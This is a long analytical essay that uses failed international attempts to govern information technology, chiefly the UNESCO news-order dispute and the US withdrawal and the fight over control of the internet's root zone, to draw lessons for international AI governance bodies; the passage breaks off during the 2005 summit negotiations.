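# What failed multilateral efforts to govern information technology predict for international AI bodies

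## How states make rules for information technology, and what counts as failure

States created what is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in the nineteenth century to pass telegrams across borders. Governments have since negotiated over radio frequencies, telephone charges, news agencies, internet addresses and hacking. Much of that work has been routine and successful. From the 1970s on, however, several attempts to write worldwide rules ended in a bloc split, in which one group of states adopted a text or joined a body and another refused or left. The main cases are the dispute over news flows at UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation; the long dispute over who should run the internet's domain names; the 2012 conference in Dubai on a telecommunications treaty; and the UN talks on cyber security and cybercrime.

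Since 2023, governments have founded international bodies for artificial intelligence and argued over treaties to limit it. Singapore has cited the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) had already asked, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, what the history of multilateral bodies suggests for AI. They warned that a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork of small ones.

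### Three forums and their voting rules

The UN General Assembly has the widest membership of the forums. All 193 UN member states have one vote each, and none has a veto. Under Chapter IV of the UN Charter, the Assembly "may make recommendations" to states. Recommendations on peace and security, budgets and a few other "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Other decisions need a simple majority.

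In practice, delegates mostly avoid voting. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student simulations, the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, which means only that no state asked for a vote. A state that dislikes a paragraph can let the text through and explain its reservations on the record. But if any one of the 193 member states requests a vote, the consensus ends. Delegates seek consensus because nobody can enforce a recommendation, and a state that did not vote for one is less likely to carry it out.

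UNESCO has a narrower remit, but it has always included the mass media. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), first adopted in 1945, directs UNESCO to recommend agreements that promote "the free flow of ideas by word and image". Its General Conference meets every two years, again with one vote per state. It can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority and a convention, which is a treaty, by a two-thirds majority. Members don't have to accept either, but each must submit the text to its competent authorities within a year and report on what it did.

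A member can also leave. Notice of withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect on 31 December of the following year. The United States left this way at the end of 1984, according to the secretary of state's letter in the U.S. Department of State's *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* (1984). In 1995 the General Conference voted to change the notice period to a flat twenty-four months. Two-thirds of the members must accept the amendment before it comes into force, and this had not happened by the 2022 edition.

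The ITU has more legal machinery than the other forums. Its highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years and can amend the ITU's constitution if two-thirds of the delegations with the right to vote approve. Separate world conferences revise two sets of binding rules, the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). The Dubai conference dealt with the ITRs. The ITU also prefers consensus, but when consensus fails, a proposal passes if more delegations vote yes than no, according to *What's the difference between types of texts?*, the ITU's short guide to conference procedure. Abstentions do not count towards the majority, but if they exceed half the votes cast, the conference must postpone the decision to a later meeting.

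The Internet Governance Project, a group of researchers who follow internet policy, reported that delegates in Dubai carried a contested amendment by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. With 110 votes cast, 56 would have been enough to pass it, and more than 55 abstentions would have forced a delay. Delegations from 56 of the 193 member states could therefore have added wording to a treaty text over the objections of every large telecommunications power.

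### Why a majority cannot bind a state that refuses

A majority of states can decide only the wording of a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. A treaty is made in stages.

Adoption fixes the wording. At an international conference the default rule is a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. Signature comes next and, for most large treaties, does not yet bind. A state that signs subject to ratification promises only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the act by which the state consents to the treaty, usually after its parliament has had a say. Under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state without that state's consent, and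 under Article 40 the same goes for amendments: a party to the old treaty that stays out of the amended one keeps the old one. (A treaty rule can still reach an outsider if it hardens into customary law, but that takes more than one conference.)

A state that accepts most of a treaty can attach a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of particular clauses for that state. The treaty may forbid reservations, and a state may not attach one that is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. The United States attached conditions of this kind when it accepted the ITRs in 1988.

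Signing is a much bigger step at the ITU than in most treaty-making, which helps explain why diplomats in Dubai cared so much about who signed. Under Article 54 of the ITU constitution, a revision of the regulations enters into force only for states that have notified their consent. However, a state that signs the revision starts applying it provisionally unless it objects when signing, and if it then stays silent for thirty-six months after the revision enters into force, the ITU treats it as having consented. This deadline doesn't apply to a state that never signs, so a government with doubts has good reason not to sign.

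According to the ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (Dubai, 2012)*, 151 countries took part and 89 signed, and the new regulations entered into force on 1 January 2015. They apply only among the states that accepted them. Between one of those states and a state that refused, the Vienna rules keep in force the last treaty both had joined, the 1988 version.

Even states that accept the ITU's regulations apply them through their own national laws, and nobody can make them do it. Lawfare's *WCIT-12*, a primer from the week before the Dubai conference, argued that neither the ITU nor its regulations had any means of enforcement or dispute resolution. That slightly overstates the case, since the ITU's constitution provides for arbitration, with a compulsory procedure among states that have joined an optional protocol.

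### Resolutions, treaties, standards and talk

People often describe texts as binding or non-binding and leave it there, which hides how differently the non-binding ones work.

A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to governments. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) says such resolutions carry political and moral weight because every state has a seat, and gives as an example the Assembly's resolution on safe AI, which drew on a framework that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. An ITU resolution, by contrast, is usually an instruction to the ITU itself, and it binds the organisation's subordinate organs. Even if it requires nothing of governments, it can make the agency work on a subject that some of them want it to leave alone. States fight over ITU resolutions for this reason, which is a sound one.

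Technical standards are voluntary too, yet firms and governments mostly follow them. The ITU has more than 6,000 in force, called Recommendations, on subjects from broadband lines to optical cables. None is mandatory until a state writes it into national law. The ITU attributes the high compliance to the standards' quality and to their role in letting networks connect with each other. An operator that ignores a standard harms itself, because its equipment can't connect to its neighbours' networks. Few of the rules in the political cases disadvantage those who break them in this way.

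A discussion forum produces no rules. The standard example is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. Cihon and colleagues point out that it has no mandate even to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate agreements. States can easily join forums like this because membership requires almost nothing of them.

### The blocs, and the states between them

Nearly every case involves the same groups of states. The Western states are, roughly, the United States, Canada, most of Europe, Japan and Australia. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies opposed them. Since the 1990s, Russia and China have led the opposition, arguing that a state should control the information, networks and technology within its borders. This claim is now usually called digital sovereignty.

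Developing countries formed their own groups. The Non-Aligned Movement, which dates from a 1961 summit in Belgrade, brought together states that wanted to join neither Cold War alliance. The Group of 77 began on 15 June 1964, when 77 developing countries issued a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development. It negotiates on economic questions, often issues its declarations jointly with China, and has grown to 134 members. Its members hold more than two-thirds of the seats in the General Assembly, so they could pass any resolution without Western votes if they all voted for it.

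It seldom agrees that fully, and many of its members have taken their own positions on internet governance. After Dubai, Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus tried to identify the states whose positions might change, in a study summarised in New America's *Visualizing Swing States in the Global Internet Governance Debate* (2014). They began with the 144 states that had either signed the new ITRs or publicly opposed them. They set aside most of the states whose position matched their memberships or political system, along with the poorest and smallest countries, and ranked the rest on twelve indicators such as internet access and the strength of civil society. The result was a list of thirty "swing states". India, Kenya and the Philippines were among those that had opposed the treaty. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had signed it, as had Mexico, South Korea and Turkey, even though those three belonged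 to the OECD, the club of mostly rich market democracies.

The list is useful, but it relies on one conference, and New America describes signatures as votes. The ITU votes by show of hands or secret ballot and has never taken a roll call. The official list of signatories is therefore the closest thing to a voting record, but a government may decline to sign for reasons unrelated to the internet. New America's later analysis, *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN*, sorted states into a "global and open" camp, a "sovereign and controlled" camp and 50 undecided "Digital Deciders", and cautioned that a UN vote reveals little about what an undecided government intends to do at home.

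### Multilateral or multistakeholder

Many of the disputes stem from a disagreement about who should take part in decisions. In multilateral decision-making, only governments decide, usually with one vote each. In multistakeholder decision-making, governments take part alongside companies, engineers and civil society groups. The usual example is ICANN, the private non-profit corporation that coordinates the domain name system and receives governments' views through an advisory committee.

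Real institutions mix the two. Companies can join the ITU as Sector Members, chair technical meetings and help adopt standards. They cannot vote at its treaty conferences, although a government may include company staff in its delegation.

The choice between the two models affects which states have influence. In a one-state-one-vote body, Jamaica's vote counts as much as that of the United States. In an open technical body, influence tends to go to whoever can send skilled people to every meeting, and Cihon and colleagues observe that splitting an issue among many institutions makes full participation hardest for poorly funded states. At Dubai, as Hulvey (2022) recounts, China urged governments to support a greater role for the ITU, while the United States opposed giving any intergovernmental organisation a part in running the internet. Both came to treat a vote on a technical treaty as an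 ideological one. Lawfare was sceptical of the contrast between the models, arguing that states also pursue national interests through bodies like ICANN, which the United States had created and still indirectly controlled in 2012. That seems right about ICANN at the time, but the models still differ because a government with only an advisory seat cannot outvote anyone.

### Three ways to fail, and four questions

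"Failure" covers three different outcomes, and a case can be one without being the others.

Negotiations may end without an adopted text. This is the easiest failure to spot, though a state that prefers the status quo may be satisfied with that outcome.

States may adopt a text that key states refuse. A key state is one whose participation the text needs to work, so counting signatures can mislead. At Dubai, 89 countries signed the rules, a clear majority of those present, but the United States, which has the most control over the internet, did not.

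States may also adopt a text that changes nothing. This kind of failure is the hardest to establish, because it requires guessing what governments would have done without the text. It can also result from trying to avoid a refusal. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth against depth. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators cut its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. But a weakly worded text can still have an effect. Lawfare expected any revised ITRs to be vague and unenforceable, but thought a regulator in, say, Mongolia who wanted to charge Google for carrying its traffic could still cite them as legal or political cover.

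To compare cases with such different endings, it helps to put the same four questions to each.

1. What did the states pressing for change demand? A request for aid or training is easier to grant than a transfer of control.
2. Who held the existing advantage? The state that gains most from present arrangements, the incumbent, can often live without a new agreement. What a state gets if talks fail is its outside option, and a good one makes refusal cheap.
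3. How was the decision taken? Consensus gives every state a way to block, whereas a majority vote lets the larger side finish a text that the smaller side then declines.
4. What happened afterwards? The losers may comply, leave, or take the issue to an organisation whose membership or voting rule suits them better, which is known as forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most of the successful examples. When developing countries raised intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, richer states pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over those countries' protests.

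## UNESCO and the New World Information and Communication Order, 1973 to 1985

The first of these disputes was about news. In the early 1970s most foreign news came through four agencies, the Associated Press and United Press International in the United States, Reuters in Britain and Agence France-Presse in France. An editor in Kenya who wanted a story from Nigeria often had to buy it from one of them. Many newly independent states objected that outsiders decided what the world heard about them, and at UNESCO they called for a New World Information and Communication Order ("the information order"). The United States, UNESCO's largest funder, had left UNESCO by the end of 1984.

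### The complaint and the free-flow principle

Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement set out the complaint in a declaration in New Delhi in July 1976, which Nordenstreng's *The New World Information and Communication Order* quotes at length. They argued that a few countries owned the means of communication, so the rest received information passively. People in poor countries saw each other, and even themselves, through agencies based elsewhere. In the ministers' view, "freedom of information" therefore meant that a few owners were free to spread what they liked, while everyone else lost in practice the right to inform and be informed. The ministers also complained that the international media had played down or misrepresented what non-aligned governments were doing.

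The last complaint differs from the others because training and transmitters can make up for a shortage of reporters but can't make Reuters cover a government more favorably.

Few people denied that there was a shortage of information facilities. In 1962 the UN General Assembly noted that 70% of the world's population lacked adequate ones. Rich countries owned most of the transmitters and satellites and had claimed many of the best radio frequencies. According to a Nautilus Institute paper (2012), the United States accepted that there was an imbalance and supported training and technology transfer, but refused to compromise on the First Amendment or the free market.

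The Western side relied on the principle of the free flow of information, which holds that news and ideas should cross borders without governments blocking or steering them. UNESCO's constitution endorses this principle. Critics such as the American scholar Herbert Schiller saw it as an instrument of cultural domination, because open borders most help those who already own news agencies and film studios. One can accept Schiller's point about who gains and still think government control would be worse.

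Much of the detailed record comes from Kaarle Nordenstreng, a Finnish media scholar who supported the information order, headed the Prague-based International Organization of Journalists and helped draft one of UNESCO's texts. He quotes his opponents at length, but his judgments need to be read more cautiously than his chronology.

### From Algiers to the Mass Media Declaration

At a 1973 summit in Algiers, 75 non-aligned countries called for "concerted action" on mass communication (Nordenstreng, 2011, *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*). The following year, developing countries got the UN General Assembly to adopt a declaration on a New International Economic Order, and they soon wanted an equivalent for information. In 1976, a symposium in Tunis called for one. Ministers meeting in New Delhi set up a pool through which national news agencies could exchange stories, and a summit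 in Colombo declared that a new information order was as vital as the economic one.

The Soviet Union had separately pressed since the early 1970s for a UNESCO declaration on the mass media. The draft that reached the General Conference in Nairobi in 1976 alarmed Western governments because it referred to a UN resolution that equated Zionism with racism, and because it suggested that states were responsible for the international activities of all media under their jurisdiction. That responsibility would give governments a reason to control their newspapers' foreign coverage. After failing to reach consensus, the preparatory meeting had passed the draft by a vote in which Eastern and developing states outnumbered the West.

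The same majority could have adopted the draft declaration in Nairobi, but the United States threatened to leave UNESCO, and Western diplomats offered developing countries help with their media if they dropped the draft. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, UNESCO's Senegalese director-general, found a compromise: the conference postponed the declaration for two years, and an international commission would study the whole subject. A report prepared for the US Senate's foreign relations committee at about this time warned that the United States had "more to lose than any other nation" from the information order, but could avoid losing if it acted.

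M'Bow then gave the declaration to three negotiators: a British journalist, a Peruvian journalist and diplomat, and Nordenstreng. The General Conference adopted their compromise by consensus in November 1978, after further bargaining. The final text omitted the clause on state responsibility and the reference to Zionism. Its title no longer referred to the "use" of the mass media, which implied that somebody was using them, but to their "contribution" to peace, human rights and the struggle against racism, apartheid and incitement to war. The text endorsed both the free flow of information that the West wanted and the better balance that the developing countries wanted.

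### What the MacBride commission recommended

Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister and a founder of Amnesty International, chaired the commission. It had sixteen members from all the main groups of states and finished its work in 1980. UNESCO's *The MacBride Report 1980* (1980) contains 82 recommendations. Many are uncontroversial, such as strengthening national news agencies, building radio networks before television networks, increasing the supply of newsprint, lowering the rates for sending news, and dividing radio frequencies and satellite orbits more fairly.

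The commission was closer to the Western position on press freedom than its reputation suggests. It called for an end to censorship and said foreign correspondents should have access to unofficial as well as official sources. It accepted codes of ethics only if journalists wrote them without government interference, and it preferred a voluntary right of reply to an international rule. It declined to propose special protection for journalists because some authority would then have to decide who counted as a journalist, which could lead to licensing.

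The commission was much less friendly to media companies. It preferred non-commercial media, and it wanted less influence for advertisers and legal limits on concentrated ownership. It also said transnational companies should give governments, on request, the information needed to make and apply laws.

An appendix listed ideas for further study that the commission had not approved. One was an international charge on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, with the proceeds going to developing countries. Another was a right of appeal for journalists who lost or never received identity cards. People who feared licensing could cite this proposal as evidence, since it assumed that somebody would issue the cards.

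Members recorded their dissents in notes to the text. Elie Abel, an American journalist, said the commission had seen no evidence that commercial pressures necessarily harm the flow of news. He called it "a travesty" to discuss monopolies in countries where the state or the only legal party ran the media. Sergei Losev, head of the Soviet news agency TASS, rejected the passage on unofficial sources as "completely unacceptable" and said censorship was a matter for each country's own laws. MacBride wanted a special status for journalists and thought his colleagues too timid about protecting them. Abel and the Canadian broadcaster Betty Zimmerman opposed a proposed UNESCO centre on communication. Abel objected to the proposal on its merits, and Zimmerman objected because the members had not discussed it properly.

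The novelist Gabriel García Márquez and the Chilean diplomat Juan Somavía dissented from the opposite side. They accepted that poor countries needed equipment but argued that money and training could not solve the problem. They also argued that a "Marshall Plan" for communications would spread Western values and serve transnational companies.

### Belgrade and the aid programme

The General Conference took up the report in Belgrade in the autumn of 1980 and adopted by consensus a resolution listing eleven considerations on which the information order "could be based". These included freedom of the press, the removal of internal as well as external obstacles to the free flow of information, and action against harmful monopolies, "public or private". Under a separate clause, the order "should be based" on the international law in the UN Charter. Nordenstreng considers this the most important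 part of the resolution. He seems to overstate its importance, since member states had already accepted the Charter and the clause did not specify what newspapers or governments had to do.

The resolution settled so little that American and Soviet officials could both claim success. Sarah Goddard Power of the US State Department said the West had continued to turn UNESCO away from "Soviet-inspired" approaches. Yuri Kashlev, of the Soviet commission for UNESCO, called Belgrade a major victory for socialist and developing countries.

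A Venezuelan proposal met more resistance. It asked M'Bow to begin studies that might lead to a formal declaration on the information order, and Western delegations feared a repeat of the long fight over the Mass Media Declaration. A committee passed the proposal by 51 votes to 6, with 26 abstentions. The United States, Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Japan and New Zealand voted against it.

The Belgrade conference also set up the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC). The idea went back to 1978, when John Reinhardt, head of the US delegation, offered American support for regional training centres and satellite services in rural areas. Developing countries had wanted a special fund inside UNESCO, but the compromise was closer to the American plan. Rich countries would provide skills and equipment, and the principle of free flow would stand.

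By April 1984 the United States had offered only $1.4 million for projects on IPDC's list, compared with its annual contribution of $43 million to UNESCO's regular budget. The $1.4 million was all for training, and the United States planned to pay recipients directly instead of going through UNESCO. About $200,000 had gone to a mass communication institute in Kenya and $120,000 to fellowships at a telecommunications training institute in the United States. The Nautilus Institute paper attributes the decline in American support to UNESCO's absorption of the programme and to the growing politicisation of its work.

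Nordenstreng agrees that IPDC never raised enough money to meet the need, but sees the cause differently. He argues that developing countries would not drop their demand for a new information order because it was their "political currency to buy infrastructure", and the West would never have offered anything without the threat of unwelcome rules. If so, the bargain was unstable from the start, because donors wanted the demands to stop before they paid more, while recipients had reason to think that donors would stop paying once the demands ended.

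### The press campaign and the Talloires Declaration

American publishers had founded the World Press Freedom Committee in 1976 to fight the information order. Its first target was a UNESCO conference on national communication policies, held in Costa Rica that year. The campaign grew after Belgrade. In May 1981 the committee and the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University brought 63 delegates from 21 countries to Talloires, in the French Alps. Most came from Western media, but some were from developing countries such as Egypt, Jamaica and Malaysia.

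The Talloires Declaration called press freedom a basic human right. The delegates urged UNESCO to stop trying to regulate the world's news and to look for practical ways to help media in poor countries. Their positions on licensing and codes of ethics were fairly close to the MacBride commission's.

Nordenstreng objects that human rights law protects the expression of individuals, not press companies, but this is weak because individuals often exercise the right through newspapers. His objection that the delegates were mostly owners, managers and leading journalists is stronger, because several international federations of working journalists backed the information order and denied in 1982 that it meant censorship or licensing. But one of those federations was his own, which had its headquarters in a communist state with a controlled press.

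The campaign quickly found support in Washington. The House of Representatives passed the "Beard amendment", which would withhold the US contribution if UNESCO acted to license journalists, censor news or impose mandatory codes. In September 1981 President Reagan endorsed the Talloires Declaration in a letter to the Speaker of the House and warned that the United States could not keep supporting a UNESCO that had abandoned its original purposes.

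### The withdrawals and the money

Jean Gerard, the US ambassador to UNESCO, delivered the notice of withdrawal to M'Bow's office in Paris at the end of December 1983. Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* reported that the notice followed three years of discontent and a six-month review. The United States left a year later, and Britain and Singapore followed at the end of 1985.

Other states had left UNESCO before the United States did. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left in 1952 and 1953, when Western states dominated the membership, and Poland complained that UNESCO was becoming a "docile instrument of the cold war". All three returned in 1954. South Africa left at the end of 1956 over UNESCO's publications on race. UNESCO lost little money from these departures (South Africa had paid 0.7% of the budget) but a great deal from the American one.

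In his report to the executive board, published with the letters from the U.S. Department of State, M'Bow put the loss at $43.1 million a year. UNESCO's budget for 1984 and 1985 was $374.4 million, so the American share was about 23%, although accounts of the period usually give 25%. Britain paid roughly 5% and Singapore very little. Western countries supplied at least 69% of the budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US; other nations seek reform from within* (1983).

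UNESCO's officials looked to the International Labour Organisation (ILO), which the United States had left in 1977, for guidance. The ILO had received $6.5 million after asking its remaining members for donations, but had still cut its programme by $36.6 million, or nearly 22%. UNESCO's board made a similar choice in February 1985. It recommended that no other member pay higher dues to cover the gap, and told M'Bow to reduce staff and administrative costs and seek donations. The developing countries had enough votes to keep their programmes but could not pay for them.

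### Press freedom defended, or a development claim defeated?

Defenders of the exit and the press campaign say these efforts stopped a plan for state control. Rosemary Righter, a British journalist who followed the dispute closely, wrote after Belgrade that the information order implied a larger role for governments in the news. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and UNESCO at a Crossroads* argued more strongly that the scheme attacked Western "monopolies", barely addressed state-run media and posed no major problem for the Soviet Union.

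The record supports Righter's view of the 1976 draft, which included a clause on state responsibility. The Heritage Foundation's charge fits the later texts poorly. The Belgrade resolution named public as well as private monopolies, and Losev objected to the passages on censorship and unofficial sources, which suggests that they posed a problem for Moscow.

M'Bow challenged the Americans on this point in his reply of January 1984, writing that nobody could cite a line in UNESCO's programme or an act of the organisation that justified restricting the free flow of information. Nordenstreng finds no evidence that UNESCO ever did what the Beard amendment prohibited. He also claims that no Third World dictator used the information order as an excuse to suppress the media. That is much harder to establish, and a dictator who already controlled the newspapers had little need of an excuse.

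On the opposing reading, poor countries made a fair claim, and the states and companies that profited from existing arrangements defeated it. Calabrese (2005), in an anniversary essay, *The MacBride Report*, maintains that the United States left UNESCO on behalf of large American media and telecommunications companies, and that everyone involved knew this. He quotes the official letter but offers no document showing that companies asked for the exit. The companies did have a commercial interest, since the commission had proposed limits on ownership and advertising. But some critics of the information order opposed leaving. Kroeger, in *UNESCO Pullout Intent Is Reform*, reported that Leonard Sussman, who had long attacked the proposals as a threat to press freedom, wanted the United States to stay and fight for reform.

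The press-freedom reading explains the Western resistance of 1976 well. By 1980 the texts no longer contained the main threat to the press, and the development reading explains more of what followed. Western states had promised aid in return for most of the wording they wanted, but then provided little of it.

### How far the information order caused the American exit

Even scholars who sympathised with the information order disagree about why the United States withdrew from UNESCO. Calabrese says the MacBride report and the demand for a new order prompted the withdrawal. Nordenstreng calls it a myth that the information order alone caused it, and argues that the Reagan administration was turning away from multilateral bodies in which other states could outvote it.

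In the official letter, *Retiro de Estados Unidos de la UNESCO*, Secretary of State Shultz (1983) did not mention the information order. He wrote that trends in UNESCO's policy, ideological emphasis, budget and management had led it away from its founding principles. He mentioned the free flow of information once, alongside individual human rights, as a goal that cooperation outside UNESCO would not have to compromise.

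American officials were blunter in private. Two days before the letter, the State Department sent its embassy in Paris a list, now in the Reagan Library's *France (12/26/1983-01/17/1984)* folder, of points to make to the French government. The embassy was to say that the information order "directly threatens" a free press. This was one of many complaints, which also included budget growth, poor management, pro-Soviet debates and the promotion of collective rights over individual ones. The department listed three changes that might lead it to reconsider: curbs on political diversions, an end to the suppression of Western minority views, and sound budgeting and evaluation. It did not mention the information order in any of them. It also called IPDC important and hoped to keep taking part in it.

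In a memorandum of early 1984, printed with Shultz's letter, the State Department said that discontent over communications was not the main reason for leaving, though it was one of the greatest concerns and had attracted more publicity than any other part of UNESCO's work. This account matches the private instructions to Paris, which suggests that the department was not simply playing down a motive that looked self-interested.

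The timing is also evidence against the information order as the main cause of the US withdrawal. The United States stayed in UNESCO through the dispute over the 1976 draft and joined the consensus in Belgrade. By 1983 UNESCO had agreed to describe the order as "an evolving and continuous process", wording the West had insisted on because it committed nobody to fixed rules. At the close of that year's General Conference, Gerard said on behalf of the Western group that members could be proud of much of its work. She delivered the notice of withdrawal a month later. Imber (1989), in *The UNESCO Case*, points to this contrast and doubts that any evidence from the year of notice could have changed the decision.

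The complaints about money were more than a pretext, but open to dispute. American officials told France that UNESCO was the only UN agency that had just approved substantial growth in its programme. M'Bow answered that the new budget was $56 million lower than the one for 1982 and 1983. Both statements may be true. UNESCO spent much of its money in France while the dollar was rising, so a larger programme could cost fewer dollars. M'Bow added that he had proposed a lower ceiling to win wider agreement, although more than two-thirds of members were ready to vote for a higher one.

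Nordenstreng's explanation fits the Reagan years, but the United States had left the ILO under President Carter and had since returned. The Reagan administration also told France that it planned no wider retreat from the UN. A simpler explanation is that the United States lost little by leaving UNESCO because it had good alternatives to membership. The State Department described the benefits of membership as "few, declining, and replaceable". The country could stay in the Universal Copyright Convention, work with scientific bodies directly and fund training by itself.

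The information order probably mattered most because it made the US withdrawal popular. After years of coverage, American readers had come to associate UNESCO with threats to the press, and *Time* noted that even the liberal *New York Times* and *Washington Post* applauded the decision. They would probably not have applauded a withdrawal over accounting and evaluation methods.

After Federico Mayor replaced M'Bow as director-general in 1987, UNESCO went back to the language of free flow. It pulled out of a planned round table on the information order, let the MacBride report go out of print and, by Nordenstreng's account, treated the phrase as taboo. The United States did not rejoin until 2003, although it could have returned by about 1990 if the information order had been the main obstacle.

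## The World Summit on the Information Society and the domain name dispute, 1998 to 2025

By the time the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003, the argument over who controls information had moved to the internet and centred on the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. From 2000, ICANN, which is based in California, did part of the work of coordinating these names under a contract with the US government. Many governments objected that no other state had such a role. They took the complaint to the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, and later to the summit's reviews. The United States let the contract lapse in 2016 on its own conditions, without a treaty.

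### How a root zone change worked

Most of the internet has no centre, and networks pass data to each other without anyone directing the traffic. Domain names are an exception, because the same name has to lead to the same place for everyone. The naming system therefore has a single master list at the top, the root zone, which shows where to find the records for each ending, such as .com or .ke. If an ending is missing from the list, most people can't reach the websites and mail servers under it.

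Three American organisations handled changes to the list: ICANN; Verisign, the company that maintained the file; and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA (2014) set out the procedure in a slide presentation. If the managers of .ke wanted to replace one of their servers, for example, the request went through these steps:

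1. The managers sent the request to ICANN, which reviewed it and ran technical checks.
2. ICANN sent NTIA a digitally signed email that summarised the change, certified that ICANN had followed its procedures and asked for authorisation.
3. NTIA checked that the message was secure and complete, then authorised Verisign to go ahead.
4. Verisign ran its own checks, edited the file and told NTIA and ICANN which version would contain the change.
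5. ICANN told the managers.

Creating a domain ending or assigning it to a new manager required an extra step, in which ICANN first sent NTIA a report and a recommendation. In November 2014, NTIA received 47 requests to change the root zone file and 22 to create or reassign domain endings, and it answered each within a day. Nobody seriously disputed these facts. *Control is Dead Long Live Control* (2022), from the PIR Center, a Russian policy institute, describes the same division of labour, with ICANN and NTIA doing the paperwork and Verisign the technical work.

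NTIA called its role in the third step "clerical" and "judgment free". Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, disagreed in a comment under CircleID's *NTIA reveals how it manages the root zone* (2014). He wrote that NTIA had imposed these steps on itself and could drop them at any time, ignore ICANN and send Verisign its own instructions. Both were right, because NTIA did follow the steps in practice but had the power to abandon them. An American official could in principle have ordered Verisign to delete a hostile country's domain ending, though there is no known case of this.

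### Why other states objected to a power the United States seldom used

American officials had said from the start that the role was temporary. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) recounts how President Clinton told the Commerce Department in 1997 to privatise the domain name system, and how NTIA signed an agreement with the newly founded ICANN the following year. In 2000 NTIA gave ICANN a contract, at no cost to the government, to perform the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions until the handover was complete. These were clerical functions that included the root zone work. New contracts followed in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012. The Heritage Foundation's *Stakeholder Perspectives on the IANA Transition* attributes the repeated delays to doubts about ICANN and to a "perceived value in retaining U.S. influence". The delays gave other governments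 reason to wonder how long the American role would last.

They also had specific grievances, and *Jefferson Rebuffed* (Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz, 2007) describes several of them. In August 2005 ICANN's board postponed a decision on .xxx, a proposed domain ending for pornography sites, after the US government protested. It rejected the proposal the next year. ICANN had also written a procedure for domain name disputes that drew on American trademark law, and had hinted that it might reassign national endings whose managers refused to follow it. The manager of Iraq's ending, .iq, was a man in Texas who went to prison for funding a terrorist organisation, so Iraqis could not use it until late 2005.

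The Iraqi case is weaker evidence of American influence than it looks. After the 2003 invasion, the American administrator in Baghdad asked ICANN to give .iq to the incoming Iraqi government, and ICANN refused, saying Iraq was not yet stable enough. The .xxx case is better evidence, but even there the American government pressed ICANN by letter and didn't use its control of the root zone file. ICANN approved .xxx in 2011 despite that pressure.

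The stronger objection was to the United States having the power to remove a country's national domain, even if it never abused that power. A country that runs its banks and ministries under its own domain depends on whoever can remove it. In 2005 a Brazilian delegate complained that "only one nation decides for all of us". A record of good behaviour doesn't answer this complaint, because states don't usually accept another state's power over them just because it is used responsibly. American control also helps explain why the United States was in no hurry to reach an agreement. If talks failed, the existing arrangement would continue, and it suited the Americans.

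### Geneva and the four oversight models

The ITU proposed the summit in 1998, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in December 2001. Governments met in Geneva in 2003 and agreed on general principles and a plan of action for spreading information technology, but not on who should pay for it or who should control the internet's central functions. They asked the UN secretary-general to set up a Working Group on Internet Governance to study the question of control before the summit's second phase in Tunis.

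The group had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who served in a personal capacity and met four times. The United States did not take part. IP-Watch, an intellectual property news service, reported that it wanted to avoid having to agree to the final report. On 30 June 2005, two weeks before that report came out, the US government announced in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) that it would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone. In a mailing list message that day, *US Commerce Dept drops a bombshell*, Mueller (2005) wrote that Washington had repudiated the whole process in advance. Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, had no obvious reason to exaggerate in the other governments' favour.

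The group did agree on some things. According to the United Nations' *Independent Group Submits Report on Internet Governance* (2005), it proposed a global forum for discussion and ruled out government involvement in daily operations. Pinsent Masons' *Internet governance four ideas no consensus* adds the principle most awkward for Washington, that no single government should have a "pre-eminent role". But the members could not agree on what should replace the American role, so they offered four models:

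- **No new body.** ICANN would carry on, perhaps with a stronger advisory committee of governments.
- **A council for public policy.** A new body would deal with policy questions raised by ICANN's work and perhaps with others that no organisation covered.
- **A UN-linked body above ICANN.** ICANN would answer to it, and states could use it to negotiate internet treaties.
- **Three new bodies.** They would handle policy, oversight and global coordination respectively, with an internationalised ICANN linked to the UN.

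Only the model without a new body was at all likely to satisfy the United States. The other three needed its cooperation, because the contract was American and both ICANN and Verisign were American corporations.

### The European shift and the American refusal

The European Union kept a low profile until the evening of 28 September 2005, when it called for a "new cooperation model" at a preparatory meeting in Geneva. David Hendon, a British civil servant, spoke for the EU because Britain held its presidency. ITU's *Cracks appear in Fortress Internet* (2005) described the move as a radical shift away from the camp that defended the status quo.

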